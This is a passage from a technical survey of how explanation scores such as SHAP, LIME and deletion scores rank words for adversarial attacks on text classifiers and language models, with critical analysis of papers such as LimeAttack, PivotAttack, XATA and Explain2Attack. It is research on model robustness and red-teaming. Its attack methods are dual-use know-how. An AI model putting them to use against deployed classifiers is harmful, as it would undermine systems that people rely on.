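If the attack can remove only one word, the deletion score always picks the better one, because it is exactly the fall in probability from removing that word alone. If the attack can remove two, following the Shapley order removes "superb" and "moving", and the label flips, but following the deletion order removes "debut" and one word of praise, and the remaining word of praise keeps the prediction positive.

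Shapley values accurately predict the effect of deleting two words only when words that interact are deleted together. The scores of "superb" and "moving" sum to 0.45, which is exactly how much the probability falls when both are deleted. The scores of "superb" and "debut" sum to 0.325, but deleting them lowers the probability by only 0.15, because "moving" makes up for the loss of "superb".

When more words are redundant, an attacker following the Shapley order needs more edits to lower the probability. Suppose that in "Superb, moving, brilliant debut", any one of the three words of praise raises the probability by 0.45 and the other two then add nothing, while "debut" adds 0.10 regardless. Each word of praise has a Shapley value of 0.15, so all three rank above "debut". An attacker who deletes two words in this order doesn't change the probability, whereas the deletion order lowers it by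 0.10 by starting with "debut". A third deletion in the Shapley order removes the last word of praise and flips the label.

Neither ranking is better for every number of edits. Shapley values average over coalitions of every size, but an attacker who may change two words out of 20 only encounters coalitions that are nearly full.

### Whether the order stays valid

TextFooler ranks the words once and never revises the order, which is harmless if the words act separately but can waste edits if they interact. Suppose two words raise the probability by 0.40 only when both are present, and a third word adds 0.15 by itself. Shapley values (0.20 for each word in the pair) and deletion scores (0.40 each) both rank the pair above the third word. But deleting one word of the pair removes the whole 0.40, so the attacker should then delete the third word, because deleting the other word of the pair would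 have no further effect.

Ranking the words again after each edit fixes this case but takes more queries. For three edits in a 20-word sentence, deletion scores would take 58 queries instead of 21, and KernelSHAP with 200 queries per estimate would take 600. Ranking again also doesn't fix every case. In "Superb moving debut", fresh deletion scores still lead the attacker to delete "debut" first, and the score is 0.70 after two deletions. This happens because deleting one word at a time doesn't show that "superb" and "moving" each make up for the loss of the other.

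There is some evidence that small edits can substantially change the word scores of real classifiers. *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (2022) presents an algorithm that alters a text to change its explanation considerably while keeping the prediction the same. The algorithm significantly reduced the correlation between the original and new scores for six model architectures on each of five datasets. But it searches for edits that disturb the explanation, so this is close to a worst case. Edits chosen only to change the label may leave the rest of the ranking mostly intact.

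### What removal reveals about replacement

When KernelSHAP handles absent words by deletion or masking, it never runs the victim on "Excellent moving debut". Two victims could give identical outputs for all eight coalitions of the original review, and so have identical Shapley values, even if one treats "excellent" like "superb" and the other has learned to associate it with sarcasm. Deletion scores have the same limitation. Either method can rank a word first when it has no effective substitute, or rank a word last when its substitutes would flip the label.

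A theorem about numerical features makes a similar, more general point. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers someone who sees only a feature's score and wants to know how the model would respond to a small change in that feature's current value. This resembles an attacker's problem, and it is even closer to algorithmic recourse, in which a rejected loan applicant asks what to change to get a different decision.

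The theorem covers scores that satisfy completeness (another name for local accuracy) and linearity. Linearity here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function. Shapley values have both properties.

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the question as a choice between two hypotheses, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "the output falls". Specificity is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true, each for the least favourable model. For any decision rule that uses only the scores,

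$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip that ignores the model already achieves equality, so the scores give no guaranteed improvement over guessing.

The proof relies on the baseline. If the output depends on only one feature, the two properties force that feature's score to equal the current output minus the average output over the baseline. Whatever the model's behaviour near the current input, one can then give the score any chosen value by changing only the model's behaviour far away. Two models with opposite local behaviour can therefore have the same score.

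The theorem assumes that the feature varies continuously and that the class of possible models is rich enough, as it generally is for neural networks. According to Bilodeau and colleagues, the same proof works for discrete features with more than a few possible values. This seems to include a word position, which can hold any of thousands of words.

They also ran experiments, though none used text. They computed SHAP scores for ten neural networks on each of five tabular datasets, using KernelExplainer with 100 background examples and 500 coalitions. One task was to decide whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and the other was to decide whether the output was unusually sensitive to small changes in a feature. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks, but on three image datasets every method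 was close to chance.

The first task is somewhat unfair to SHAP. Suppose a linear model's output rises with income. A person with a below-average income gets a negative score for income because it lowers the output relative to the average, yet raising that income would increase the output. The score correctly explains the difference from the baseline, but the task uses it to predict the effect of changing the income. The sensitivity task is a better parallel to word ranking because it uses only the size of the score.

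The theorem also concerns the worst-case model, and an attacker doesn't need a guarantee. Highly ranked words only have to be better targets than random ones in most sentences. In Jin and colleagues' ablation, choosing words at random left accuracy more than 55 points higher than choosing them by deletion score, so deletion scores meet this standard. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which doesn't cover deletion scores because they are not complete. But it shows that, in trained text classifiers, the effect of removing a word can be a useful guide to the effect of replacing it, even though the two need not agree.

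Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then testing it directly by querying the model. In one example with ten features, they calculate that about 20,000 evaluations are enough to detect sensitivity to small changes more than 90% of the time with no false alarms. An attack could apply this advice by scoring each word by the effect of its permitted substitutes. With 50 substitutes for each of 20 words, that would take 1,000 queries. Ranking the words by deletion takes 21 queries, but it is a guess at which words have substitutes that would succeed.

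### XATA's case for explanation scores

*Additive Feature Attribution Explainable Methods to Craft Adversarial Attacks for Text Classification* (Chai, Liang and colleagues, 2023) makes the most direct case for replacing the usual scores with LIME or SHAP. It argues that gradient scores have trouble capturing whether a token supports or opposes the prediction. The length of a gradient vector, for instance, is never negative, so a word that works against the prediction can rank as high as one that supports it. The paper also argues that deletion scores suffer from overlapping sensitivities, which is the problem with "superb" and "moving".

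Their attack, XATA, keeps the usual two-phase design. It first uses LIME or SHAP to estimate how sensitive the victim's prediction is to each token, then alters the text according to those estimates. It needs no knowledge of the victim's internals. Chai and colleagues tested it on text classification with reviews from IMDB, Yelp and Amazon. They also tested it on text regression, where the victim returns a number instead of a class, with datasets on personality, drug reviews and text readability. Regression has no label to flip, so an attacker presumably wants to push the number up or down and therefore needs to know the sign of each word's effect.

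Chai and colleagues report that XATA outperformed gradient-based and deletion-based attacks in both tasks. The abstract of a 2021 preprint, reproduced on ScienceGate's *sensitivity estimation* page, lists LSTM, GRU, CNN and BERT as the victim models for classification and states that improved explanation methods such as SHAP led to more effective attacks. Chai and colleagues conclude that progress in explaining models also gives attackers better tools.

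The complaint about overlap is sound, as the three-word review shows. Whether it justifies switching to LIME or SHAP depends on how many queries they use. They can need hundreds for a sentence that takes about 20 with deletion scores, so a higher success rate favours them only if the total number of queries is comparable.

### LimeAttack's reply

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) disagree with XATA about attacks with access to probabilities. In *LimeAttack*, later presented at AAAI, they ran such an attack on MR, the dataset of single sentences from film reviews, once with deletion scores and once with LIME.

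| Victim | Accuracy left, deletion (%) | Accuracy left, LIME (%) | Words altered, deletion (%) | Words altered, LIME (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 1.0 | 1.0 | 11.9 | 12.4 |
| LSTM | 0.6 | 0.6 | 12.3 | 12.8 |
| BERT | 8.2 | 8.1 | 16.3 | 17.4 |

The paper almost certainly mislabels the accuracy columns as "attack success rate". Elsewhere it reports that TextFooler, which also uses deletion scores, had a 60.9% success rate against the CNN on the same dataset.

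The two rankings were equally effective, but LIME required slightly more altered words. For BERT, the difference is about a fifth of a word in an 18-word review, the average length in MR. Zhu and colleagues conclude that when the attacker can see probabilities, deletion already reflects each word's influence well.

This doesn't refute XATA, because the experiment used LIME instead of SHAP and a dataset of short texts. Both papers could be right about their own data. An 18-word sentence has little room for several words that give the classifier the same evidence. An IMDB review has about 215 words and may praise a film ten times, so deleting one word of praise reveals little about that word's importance.

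Zhu and colleagues think the case for explanation methods is stronger in the hard-label setting, where deleting one word rarely changes the label. For a sentence of $n$ words, LimeAttack creates $n$ copies with random words masked, records the victim model's label for each, and fits a linear model to the labels. Because a copy can lack several words, it is more likely to cross the decision boundary than a sentence with one word deleted. In the three-word review, the label flips only for copies that lack both "superb" and "moving".

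This sample has fewer observations than the linear model has unknowns ($n$ coefficients and a baseline), so the fitted coefficients depend on the penalty in the regression. If no copy changes the label, every coefficient is zero and the order is arbitrary. LIME's weighting also has almost no effect in the formula that Zhu and colleagues print. Their similarity measure lies between 0 and 1 and the kernel width is 25, so every copy has a weight of at least 0.998, unless their code rescales the distances first.

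Even so, the ranking helps. Zhu and colleagues attacked BERT with up to 1,000 queries per text. Using LIME's order instead of a random one raised the success rate from 30.1% to 39.3% on MR and from 32.1% to 36.5% on SST-2, another set of film-review sentences. They describe these gains as 9% and 6%, but the SST-2 figures show a gain of 4.4 points. The average number of queries fell slightly, from 157 to 153 on MR and from 148 to 133 on SST-2.

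These gains are far smaller than those in Jin and colleagues' ablation. The comparison isn't exact, because the success criteria differ and because LimeAttack keeps several partly altered texts at once, which gives it more chances to recover from a poor first choice.

### Why LimeAttack uses LIME instead of SHAP

Zhu and colleagues also tried SHAP and a decision tree for the ranking, with two query budgets. The table shows the attack success rates.

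| Ranking method | CNN on MR, 100 queries (%) | BERT on SST-2, 100 queries (%) | CNN on MR, 2,000 queries (%) | BERT on SST-2, 2,000 queries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 49.9 | 27.8 | 59.4 | 42.5 |
| SHAP | 49.7 | 27.7 | 61.2 | 44.3 |
| Decision tree | 50.1 | 27.9 | 61.6 | 44.1 |

With 100 queries, the three methods are practically tied. With 2,000, SHAP is 1.8 points ahead of LIME in both tests, or 18 of the 1,000 texts attacked in each. Zhu and colleagues chose LIME because it is simple, resembles the deletion method and, they say, has lower computational complexity than SHAP. The tie at 100 queries is a better reason, because the complexity argument is weak if SHAP here means KernelSHAP. Given the same masked copies, LIME and KernelSHAP each fit one small regression, which takes trivial time compared with querying a neural network.

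The test also gave SHAP little chance to show an advantage. Zhu and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it alters less than 10% of the words. In an 18-word review, that allows one edit, since two would be 11%. Knowing that either of two words is enough to sustain the prediction doesn't help when only one can be changed. A limit of 20% or 30% would have been a more informative test of SHAP, though the altered texts would probably have been worse.

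Comparing LimeAttack with TextFooler gives an idea of how much probabilities help an attacker. Without a query limit, LimeAttack succeeded against BERT on 47.6% of MR reviews, using 821 queries on average. TextFooler, which uses probabilities, succeeded on 46.5% with 51 queries. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to the queries needed to rank words without probabilities. But if the ranking took one query per word, as in their standard setup, it would account for only about 18 of the 821. Most of the rest must have gone on trying replacements without any sign of whether they were bringing the attack closer to success.

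### Choosing groups of words

Liang and colleagues object that LimeAttack scores words independently, which is not quite accurate because LIME masks several words at once and each coefficient reflects those joint maskings. But a list of separate scores can't show which words interact. For example, an additive victim model whose three words contribute 0.225, 0.225 and 0.10 has the same Shapley values as the model in the three-word example, although no two of its words have overlapping effects.

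*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) makes this a formal argument. It proves that scores for single features fail even for extremely simple functions with only one group of correlated features, and that scores for groups of features can succeed. By contrast, it describes the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as assuming complex functions. That is only partly fair, because although the theorem requires a rich class of possible models, the individual models in its proof are simple, with only a few linear pieces. The more useful difference is that *Sum-of-Parts* offers an alternative, which is to score groups of features.

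PivotAttack, which Liang and colleagues designed for the hard-label setting, looks for a group from the start. For a set of words $S$, it estimates the retention precision

$$p_S = P\bigl(\text{the label stays the same} \mid \text{the words in } S \text{ stay and others change at random}\bigr)$$

A pivot set is a small set of words whose retention precision exceeds a chosen threshold with high confidence. PivotAttack starts from the empty set and repeatedly adds the word that gives the highest estimated precision. A bandit algorithm selects the most informative next trial, which concentrates the queries on the sets that are hardest to tell apart.

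For one review containing "hard to resist his enthusiasm", PivotAttack selected "hard" and "resist", while LimeAttack selected "even" and "it". "Hard" and "resist" express praise only together, so changing either one could remove the praise.

The method has a logical gap because it finds words that are sufficient to keep the label, while an attacker needs words whose alteration is sufficient to change it. In "Superb moving debut", keeping "superb" guarantees a positive label whatever happens to the other two words, so "superb" alone is a pivot set. Yet deleting "superb" leaves the probability at 0.80. Liang and colleagues compare pivot words to load-bearing walls, but this review has two such words, and either one is enough to keep the label positive.

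PivotAttack has a fallback that covers this case. If queries remain after it attacks the pivot set, it continues with the other words in order of estimated retention precision. "Moving" also guarantees the label, while "debut" doesn't, so "moving" would come next. The resulting order matches the Shapley order.

With 100 queries per text, PivotAttack succeeded against BERT on 47.5% of MR reviews, compared with 40.1% for LimeAttack. Against a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 language model, the figures were 32.1% and 30.0%. Success rates are comparable only within one paper. In Zhu and colleagues' own experiments, LimeAttack succeeded against BERT on 29.2% of MR reviews with the same query budget.

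An ablation gives a better idea of what the group selection contributes. Liang and colleagues replaced the pivot set with a random set of words and attacked an LSTM. The success rate fell from 50.6% to 46.0% on MR and from 16.8% to 13.7% on Yelp, so most of PivotAttack's successes did not depend on finding the right group. They didn't try a list of individually scored words inside the same attack, so the ablation doesn't test the claim that groups are better. They acknowledge that the bandit algorithm takes many queries, which is why they add words greedily instead of comparing more combinations.

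Sufficient sets also explain why a negative result about Shapley values matters to an attacker. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva call a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction. Every word in a minimal successful attack is relevant. Suppose changing a set of words can flip the label, but only if "superb" is one of the words changed. Then the words outside the set guarantee the label together with "superb", but not without it.

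An irrelevant word is therefore one that no minimal attack needs to change. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that Shapley values can rank such a word above a relevant one. When this happens, the attacker uses some queries on the irrelevant word, and perhaps alters it unnecessarily, before moving on to the next.

### Ranking with a proxy model

An attacker can compute the ranking on a proxy model on their own computer, which takes no queries to the victim whether the method needs 20 deletions or 2,000 coalitions. The proxy also returns probabilities when the victim returns only a label. The ranking still takes computing time, and the attacker has to assume that words important to the proxy's prediction are also important to the victim's.

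Hossam, Le and colleagues (2020), in *Explain2Attack*, justify this assumption by the similarity of language across domains. A restaurant review and a film review describe different things but express approval in much the same way. They train a proxy network on labelled reviews from a similar dataset to select the few words that best predict each label. The attack ranks the words of a new text by the network's internal score for each word. It then replaces words as TextFooler does and queries the victim only about the replacements.

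The table compares the two attacks on the long reviews of IMDB and the short ones of MR.

| Victim and dataset | Queries, TextFooler | Queries, Explain2Attack | Words altered, TextFooler | Words altered, Explain2Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, IMDB | 980.5 | 873.5 | 18.7 | 22.0 |
| CNN, IMDB | 444.0 | 404.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| LSTM, IMDB | 500.2 | 440.5 | 7.6 | 11.3 |
| BERT, MR | 181.6 | 184.1 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
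| CNN, MR | 112.8 | 108.7 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| LSTM, MR | 117.5 | 114.2 | 2.5 | 2.9 |

The victims' accuracy after the two attacks differed by less than 0.6 points in every case. Hossam and colleagues emphasise the reduction in queries, which is larger for longer texts, but it is much smaller than it should be. TextFooler's ranking takes about 216 queries for an average IMDB review, and the proxy makes all of them unnecessary, yet the total fell by only 107 for BERT, 60 for the LSTM and 40 for the CNN. The attack must have used the rest on additional replacements, because the proxy's ranking was worse and more words had to change. For BERT on MR, the extra replacements took more queries than TextFooler's ranking would have.

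Hossam and colleagues also cite Explain2Attack's lower number of queries per altered word as an advantage. This ratio is misleading because it improves when an attack alters more words than it needs to. Explain2Attack altered more words than TextFooler in all eight combinations of victim model and dataset they tested.

The results may also overstate how well the method works. For each victim, Hossam and colleagues report results for the proxy training dataset that worked best, and an attacker couldn't know which one that was without trying several on the victim. They also found that changing the proxy's architecture affected the success rate, and they left for future work the question of when rankings transfer.

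A proxy is most likely to work when words are important for reasons any competent model would learn, such as the sentiment of "superb". It can't reveal associations peculiar to the victim model unless it has learned them too. In Ribeiro and colleagues' newsgroup example, the word "Posting" pointed to atheism only because of an accident in the training data. A proxy trained on other texts about religion would be unlikely to rank "Posting" highly, although that word may have been one of the easiest to exploit.

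## Experiments that compare word rankings in text attacks

An experiment can isolate the effect of a word ranking by keeping the texts, victim model and kind of edit the same and changing only the word scores. Most papers instead introduce a ranking and a way of editing together, then compare the whole attack with older ones, so a better result could come from either.

Two studies from 2025 each compared several word rankings within one attack. SHAP came first in the study on Polish text and last in the study on English text. Neither paper names the SHAP algorithm that produced its scores.

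### Polish classifiers, where SHAP came first

Chrabąszcz, Lorenc and Seweryn (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models*, wanted to test with few resources how well language models handle small errors in Polish. They fine-tuned three BERT-like models (PolBERT, HerBERT and a Polish RoBERTa) on tasks from KLEJ, a Polish benchmark. The texts were contract clauses, product reviews, Twitter messages that might contain cyberbullying, and online reviews on familiar and unfamiliar subjects. HerBERT failed to learn the cyberbullying task, which left 14 combinations of model and test set.

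The experiments compared six ways of ranking the words of each text. One was SHAP. Three used gradients: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) and Integrated Gradients (which sums gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one). The other two, Attention Rollout and Attention Gradient Rollout, trace the model's attention weights through its layers, and the second also uses gradients.

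They then edited between one and ten of the top-ranked words. Most of the ten kinds of edit were typing or spelling errors, such as hitting a neighbouring key, dropping a letter or leaving out a diacritical mark. One replaced the word with a related word from the Polish counterpart of WordNet, a database of word meanings. Unlike TextFooler, the attack didn't try several replacements and keep the best, so it couldn't make up for a poor ranking. This makes it a cleaner test of the ranking but also keeps the success rates low.

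Chrabąszcz and colleagues report that SHAP had the highest attack success rate at every number of changed words, and that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did about as well as choosing words at random. The table shows their results for neighbouring-key errors, as a percentage of the texts that the model classified correctly before the attack.

| Ranking | PolBERT, 1 word | PolBERT, 10 words | HerBERT, 1 word | HerBERT, 10 words | RoBERTa, 1 word | RoBERTa, 10 words |
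|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 5.7 | 18.8 | 3.3 | 16.3 | 5.3 | 24.9 |
| Attention Gradient Rollout | 7.0 | 23.0 | 3.3 | 13.9 | 3.8 | 21.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 4.4 | 14.9 | 2.9 | 12.6 | 4.5 | 21.9 |
| Attention Rollout | 3.0 | 17.1 | 2.4 | 13.0 | 2.7 | 17.4 |
| Plain gradient | 3.1 | 10.6 | 2.7 | 8.8 | 2.9 | 13.5 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.0 | 11.1 | 2.6 | 8.7 | 3.1 | 13.2 |

SHAP's lead is much less consistent than the summary suggests. Attention Gradient Rollout beat it on PolBERT, with a margin of more than four percentage points when ten words were changed. Across all kinds of edit, SHAP was the sole winner in 5 of the 14 combinations, tied for first in 2 and lost in 7. With each combination weighted equally, the average success rate was 10.8% for SHAP, 10.6% for Attention Gradient Rollout and 6.0% for the plain gradient. Anyone who controls the model can compute either of the top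 two scores, so these results give little reason to prefer SHAP to Attention Gradient Rollout.

Chrabąszcz and colleagues also criticise deletion scores as unfaithful to the model, but their experiment included neither deletion scores nor LIME. The study therefore doesn't show that SHAP improves on the ranking that most black-box attacks already use.

They ran SHAP with the library's default arguments and report no query counts. For text, those defaults probably select the partition method, in which case this result in favour of SHAP rankings did not come from KernelSHAP.

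### Applying the Polish ranking to language models

Chrabąszcz and colleagues next used the Polish RoBERTa as a proxy model. They ranked the words with SHAP on it, edited the top-ranked ones and gave the altered texts to three larger models: Bielik 7B, which specialises in Polish, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. All three classified the texts from instructions alone, without training on the tasks. The table again shows neighbouring-key errors, now averaged over one to ten changed words. "Correct" is the model's accuracy on the original texts, and "flipped" is the attack success rate.

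| Test set | Bielik correct (%) | Bielik flipped (%) | Mistral correct (%) | Mistral flipped (%) | Llama correct (%) | Llama flipped (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract clauses | 54 | 28.5 | 54 | 7.6 | 45 | 33.3 |
| Product reviews | 50 | 19.6 | 49 | 17.5 | 47 | 34.6 |
| Cyberbullying | 65 | 45.2 | 82 | 34.8 | 87 | 14.8 |
| Reviews, familiar subjects | 40 | 30.2 | 68 | 2.8 | 69 | 5.1 |
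| Reviews, unfamiliar subjects | 33 | 43.2 | 66 | 7.5 | 67 | 13.7 |

Several of these rates are higher than the proxy's own, but lucky guessing is a simpler explanation for some of them than a ranking that transfers very well. The contract task has only two classes, and Llama's accuracy on it was below 50%. Many of its correct answers must have been lucky, and almost any change to the text could flip such an answer. Even leaving out diacritical marks flipped 21.9% of Llama's correct answers, although this had almost no effect on the fine-tuned classifiers.

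The cyberbullying figures need similar caution. HerBERT gave every message the same label and was right 86.6% of the time, so one class makes up most of the data. RoBERTa's accuracy was slightly higher, at 88.7%. It may also have mostly predicted the common class, which would explain why neighbouring-key errors flipped 2% of its correct answers, compared with 34.8% of Mistral's.

The published results for the three language models have no random-word baseline, so they show that typing errors can change the models' answers but not how much the proxy's ranking contributed. Chrabąszcz and colleagues acknowledge that a ranking computed on the target could differ from the proxy's, and that errors in key words can also make a text hard for people to understand. In one of their examples, "polecam" ("I recommend") becomes "poleFXm".

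### English classifiers, where LIME came first

In *Subtle Shifts, Significant Threats*, Moreno-Muñoz, Ureña-López and Martínez-Cámara (2025) fine-tuned BERT, DistilRoBERTa and XLNet on four English datasets and then attacked the models. Two of the datasets contain sentences from film reviews, one contains social-media comments labelled for hate speech, and one contains lines of dialogue labelled for emotion. The texts are short, with average lengths between 14 and 33 tokens.

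An explanation method first picks the salient words of a text. A small language model then supplies one synonym for each, using the sentence as context. If it returns no synonym, the original word stays. As in the Polish study, the attack doesn't search through alternatives for one that works.

Moreno-Muñoz and colleagues compared LIME, SHAP and Captum. Captum is a software library with many explanation algorithms, and the paper doesn't say which one they used. It gives no query budget for any of the three. The measure is a new one, the Attack Score Metric, which lowers the success rate when an attack changes more of the text:

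$$\text{ASM} = \text{ASR}\cdot\sigma\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{c_i}{w_i}\right), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here ASR is the share of attacked texts whose label changed, $N$ is the number of texts, and $c_i$ is the number of changed words among the $w_i$ words of text $i$. LIME scored 0.1107, Captum 0.0895 and SHAP 0.0676.

The choice of synonym model mattered almost as much. Averaged over the explanation methods, the score ranged from 0.0767 with Qwen2.5 7B to 0.1072 with Llama 3.2 1B. The altered texts from Llama 3.2 1B were also less similar to the originals, so some of its additional successes may have come from changes in meaning. Models can also fail to follow instructions, as when Qwen2.5 responded in Chinese to a request for a synonym of "dare" in "how dare you!"

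Moreno-Muñoz and colleagues tested whether the choice of words matters by comparing the attack with two alternatives on the dialogue lines and on SST-2, one of the film-review datasets. One alternative replaced two randomly chosen words with synonyms, and the other replaced the salient words with random words.

| Dataset, synonym model | Salient words, synonyms (%) | Two random words, synonyms (%) | Salient words, random replacements (%) |
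|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, Gemma 2 9B | 9.0 | 5.4 | 37.8 |
| Dialogue, Llama 3.1 8B | 10.2 | 5.4 | 25.0 |
| SST-2, Gemma 2 9B | 15.3 | 4.0 | 48.9 |
| SST-2, Llama 3.1 8B | 17.3 | 3.9 | 63.5 |

Choosing salient words raised the success rate in all four tests, but the comparison is unfair because the random attack changed fewer words. The main attack changed roughly 20% of the words and the random one about 13 or 14%, as calculated from the published scores. The last column shows that an attack can easily raise its success rate by destroying the meaning of the text. The texts from that attack had an average cosine similarity to the originals of between 0.23 and 0.41, compared with at least 0.80 for the main attack.

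### Possible reasons for the disagreement

SHAP is the only ranking that both studies tested. Chrabąszcz and colleagues compared it with gradient and attention methods, and Moreno-Muñoz and colleagues compared it with LIME and an unnamed Captum algorithm. SHAP can beat gradient methods and still lose to LIME, so the results conflict only if the Captum scores came from one of the gradient methods that SHAP beat in Polish.

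The English comparison between Captum and SHAP is uneven because Captum didn't work with XLNet, which Moreno-Muñoz and colleagues describe as the most robust of their three victim models. Captum's average therefore leaves out a model that probably lowered the averages of LIME and SHAP.

The treatment of subwords is a likelier source of trouble. In the Polish study, a word's score is the mean of its subwords' scores, and the attack edits the whole word. In the English study, LIME works with whole words but SHAP works with subwords, and according to a footnote, the attack replaces only the subword that SHAP or Captum picks. If SHAP picks "altzy" from "schmaltzy", the language model has to find a synonym for "altzy". The experiment therefore compares LIME on whole words with SHAP on subwords.

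This could have lowered SHAP's score, because a fragment usually has no synonym and the word may stay unchanged. It could also have raised the score, because a bad replacement leaves a misspelled word, and misspellings were among the most effective edits in Polish. The effect of what the footnote describes can therefore only be inferred, but running SHAP on whole words would measure it.

The difference in measures is a poor explanation. The paper doesn't give the base of the logarithm in the Attack Score Metric (ASM), but base 10 fits its figures. With base 10, replacing two random words in the dialogue lines gives a ratio of ASM to attack success rate (ASR) that corresponds to changing 14% of the words, which matches two words in lines that average 14 tokens. With this base, the ASM is half the ASR for an attack that changes every word, 67% for one that changes a fifth of them, and 79% for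 one that changes one word in 20.

These factors are too close together to reverse the order of LIME and SHAP. SHAP's score of 0.0676 means a success rate of at most 13.5%, which it could reach only by changing every word. If LIME changed at least one word in 20, its score of 0.1107 means a success rate of at least 14.1%, so it must have flipped more labels than SHAP as well as scoring higher on the adjusted measure.

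The edits also differ. SHAP measures the effect of removing a word, and a typing error may affect a classifier in much the same way, whereas a synonym keeps most of the word's information. If this explains SHAP's success in Polish, its advantage should shrink when the attack substitutes related words instead of making typing errors.

The Polish data offer a partial test. Averaged over the three classifiers, SHAP's success rate with one edited word was 1.6 times that of the plain gradient, both for neighbouring-key errors and for related words. With ten edited words, the ratio was 1.8 for key errors and 1.5 for related words. The kind of edit may therefore have some effect, but SHAP beat the gradient even when the attack replaced words with related ones. The experiment didn't include LIME, so the results don't establish whether LIME would have gained more.

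The language of the text might matter too. *Unpacking Robustness in Inflectional Languages* (Walkowiak, Klonowski and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers develop and test most attacks on languages with little inflection. A Polish adjective changes its ending with gender and case, so a replacement has to match the grammar as well as the meaning. That makes replacement harder, but it doesn't obviously favour SHAP over another ranking.

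The best available check is Zhu and colleagues' LimeAttack experiment, in which LIME and SHAP never differed by more than 1.8 percentage points. In the English study, LIME's score was 64% higher than SHAP's, and a gap that large is probably due partly to how the attack used the scores.

### LIME in place of masking

Before these studies, Gao, Gu and colleagues (2024) compared LIME with the usual masking score in *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Example Attack against BERT*. An earlier method, BERT-Attack, ranks words by masking them one at a time and takes replacements from a BERT model. Gao and colleagues object that this ranking ignores correlations between words. Their attack also takes replacements from BERT, but it ranks the words with LIME.

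The victim was BERT-base, and they followed earlier work in attacking 1,000 texts per dataset. Lower accuracy after the attack means a stronger attack.

| Dataset | Average length (words) | Accuracy after masking attack (%) | Accuracy after LIME attack (%) | Queries, masking | Queries, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG news | 43 | 10.6 | 16.2 | 213 | 387 |
| Yelp reviews | 157 | 5.1 | 6.1 | 273 | 352 |
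| IMDB reviews | 215 | 11.4 | 4.1 | 454 | 742 |
| Fake news | 885 | 15.5 | 6.0 | 1,558 | 2,981 |

Gao and colleagues conclude that switching from masking to LIME can by itself noticeably improve an attack. It did so on the two datasets with the longest texts, but LIME was worse than masking on the other two. This pattern fits the expectation that redundancy weakens deletion scores in long texts, but four datasets are too few to establish it, and they also differ in subject and number of classes.

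LIME also used 1.3 to 1.9 times as many queries. On IMDB, it used 288 more queries, accuracy was 7.3 points lower, and fewer words were changed (3.0% instead of 4.4%). On fake news, LIME changed 4.0% of the words instead of 1.1%, or about 35 words per article instead of 10, and the similarity score fell from 0.81 to 0.65. The heavier editing may partly explain the lower accuracy there.

This is close to a test of the ranking alone, but Gao and colleagues don't show that the two attacks share every other setting. For example, their attack can replace at most a quarter of the words and considers only a limited number of top-ranked words. They also present a stronger version, which trains an agent by reinforcement learning to choose the words. This version left BERT with an average accuracy of 6.4%, compared with 8.1% for the LIME attack, but it changes much more than the ranking.

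### Explanations of the model's own mistakes

Bayer, Neiczer and colleagues (2024) used explanation scores in a different way in *XAI-Attack*. Instead of ranking the words of the text under attack, they looked for words that had already misled the victim elsewhere. The method needs only the victim's class labels, and works as follows:

1. Run the victim on labelled texts that it hasn't trained on, and collect its mistakes.
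2. Use LIME or SHAP to find the word that contributed most to each wrong answer.
3. Optionally, discard words that really do indicate the class, such as "terrific" in a film review.
4. Put each remaining word in front of texts that the victim classified correctly, and keep the results whose label changes.

The attacked model was DistilBERT, trained on English tasks from GLUE, a benchmark of language understanding. Putting "strain" in front of a film-review sentence changed the prediction from positive to negative in 1,511 cases. The word had appeared in 70 negative and 36 positive training examples, and the model had apparently learned to associate it with bad reviews.

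Bayer and colleagues don't report attack success rates, because they think such rates are a poor measure of a method's quality. Instead, they added the altered texts to the training data and measured accuracy on Adversarial GLUE, a separate collection of attacked texts that people had checked. The LIME and SHAP versions in the table both run without the optional filter.

| Task | No altered texts (%) | Altered texts found with LIME (%) | Altered texts found with SHAP (%) |
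|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 32 | 46 | 39 |
| RTE (entailment) | 58 | 80 | 47 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 55 | 78 | 56 |
| QNLI (answers to questions) | 59 | 66 | 51 |
| MNLI, mismatched (entailment) | 29 | 38 | 31 |
| MNLI, matched (entailment) | 36 | 58 | 37 |

LIME did better than SHAP on all six tests, by as much as 33 percentage points on RTE. On RTE and QNLI, adding the texts found with SHAP to the training data gave worse results than adding nothing. Bayer and colleagues observed that the words SHAP selected had little to do with the meaning of the labels, but they don't name the SHAP algorithm they used or explain why it selected those words.

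Only the explanation method changes in this experiment, so the comparison is fairly well controlled. It measures how useful the resulting texts are for training. A meaningless word that reliably flips the label would help an attacker but might teach the model little about other attacks. The result therefore can't show that SHAP would be worse at choosing which words to replace in a given sentence.

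### SHAP rankings for a chosen wrong answer

Gniewkowski, Walkowiak and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Language Deception*, tested a change to the SHAP score itself. Their goal was a targeted attack, which tries to move a text from its correct class $A$ to a particular wrong class $B$. They rank each word $w$ by

$$\Delta S(w) = S_A(w) - S_B(w)$$

where $S_A$ and $S_B$ are the word's SHAP scores for the two classes. Words that support $A$ and oppose $B$ come first. In a news item about funding for New York schools, "state" had a score of 0.021 for world news and −0.019 for business, a difference of 0.040. Replacing it with "commonwealth" changed GPT-4o-mini's answer from world news to business.

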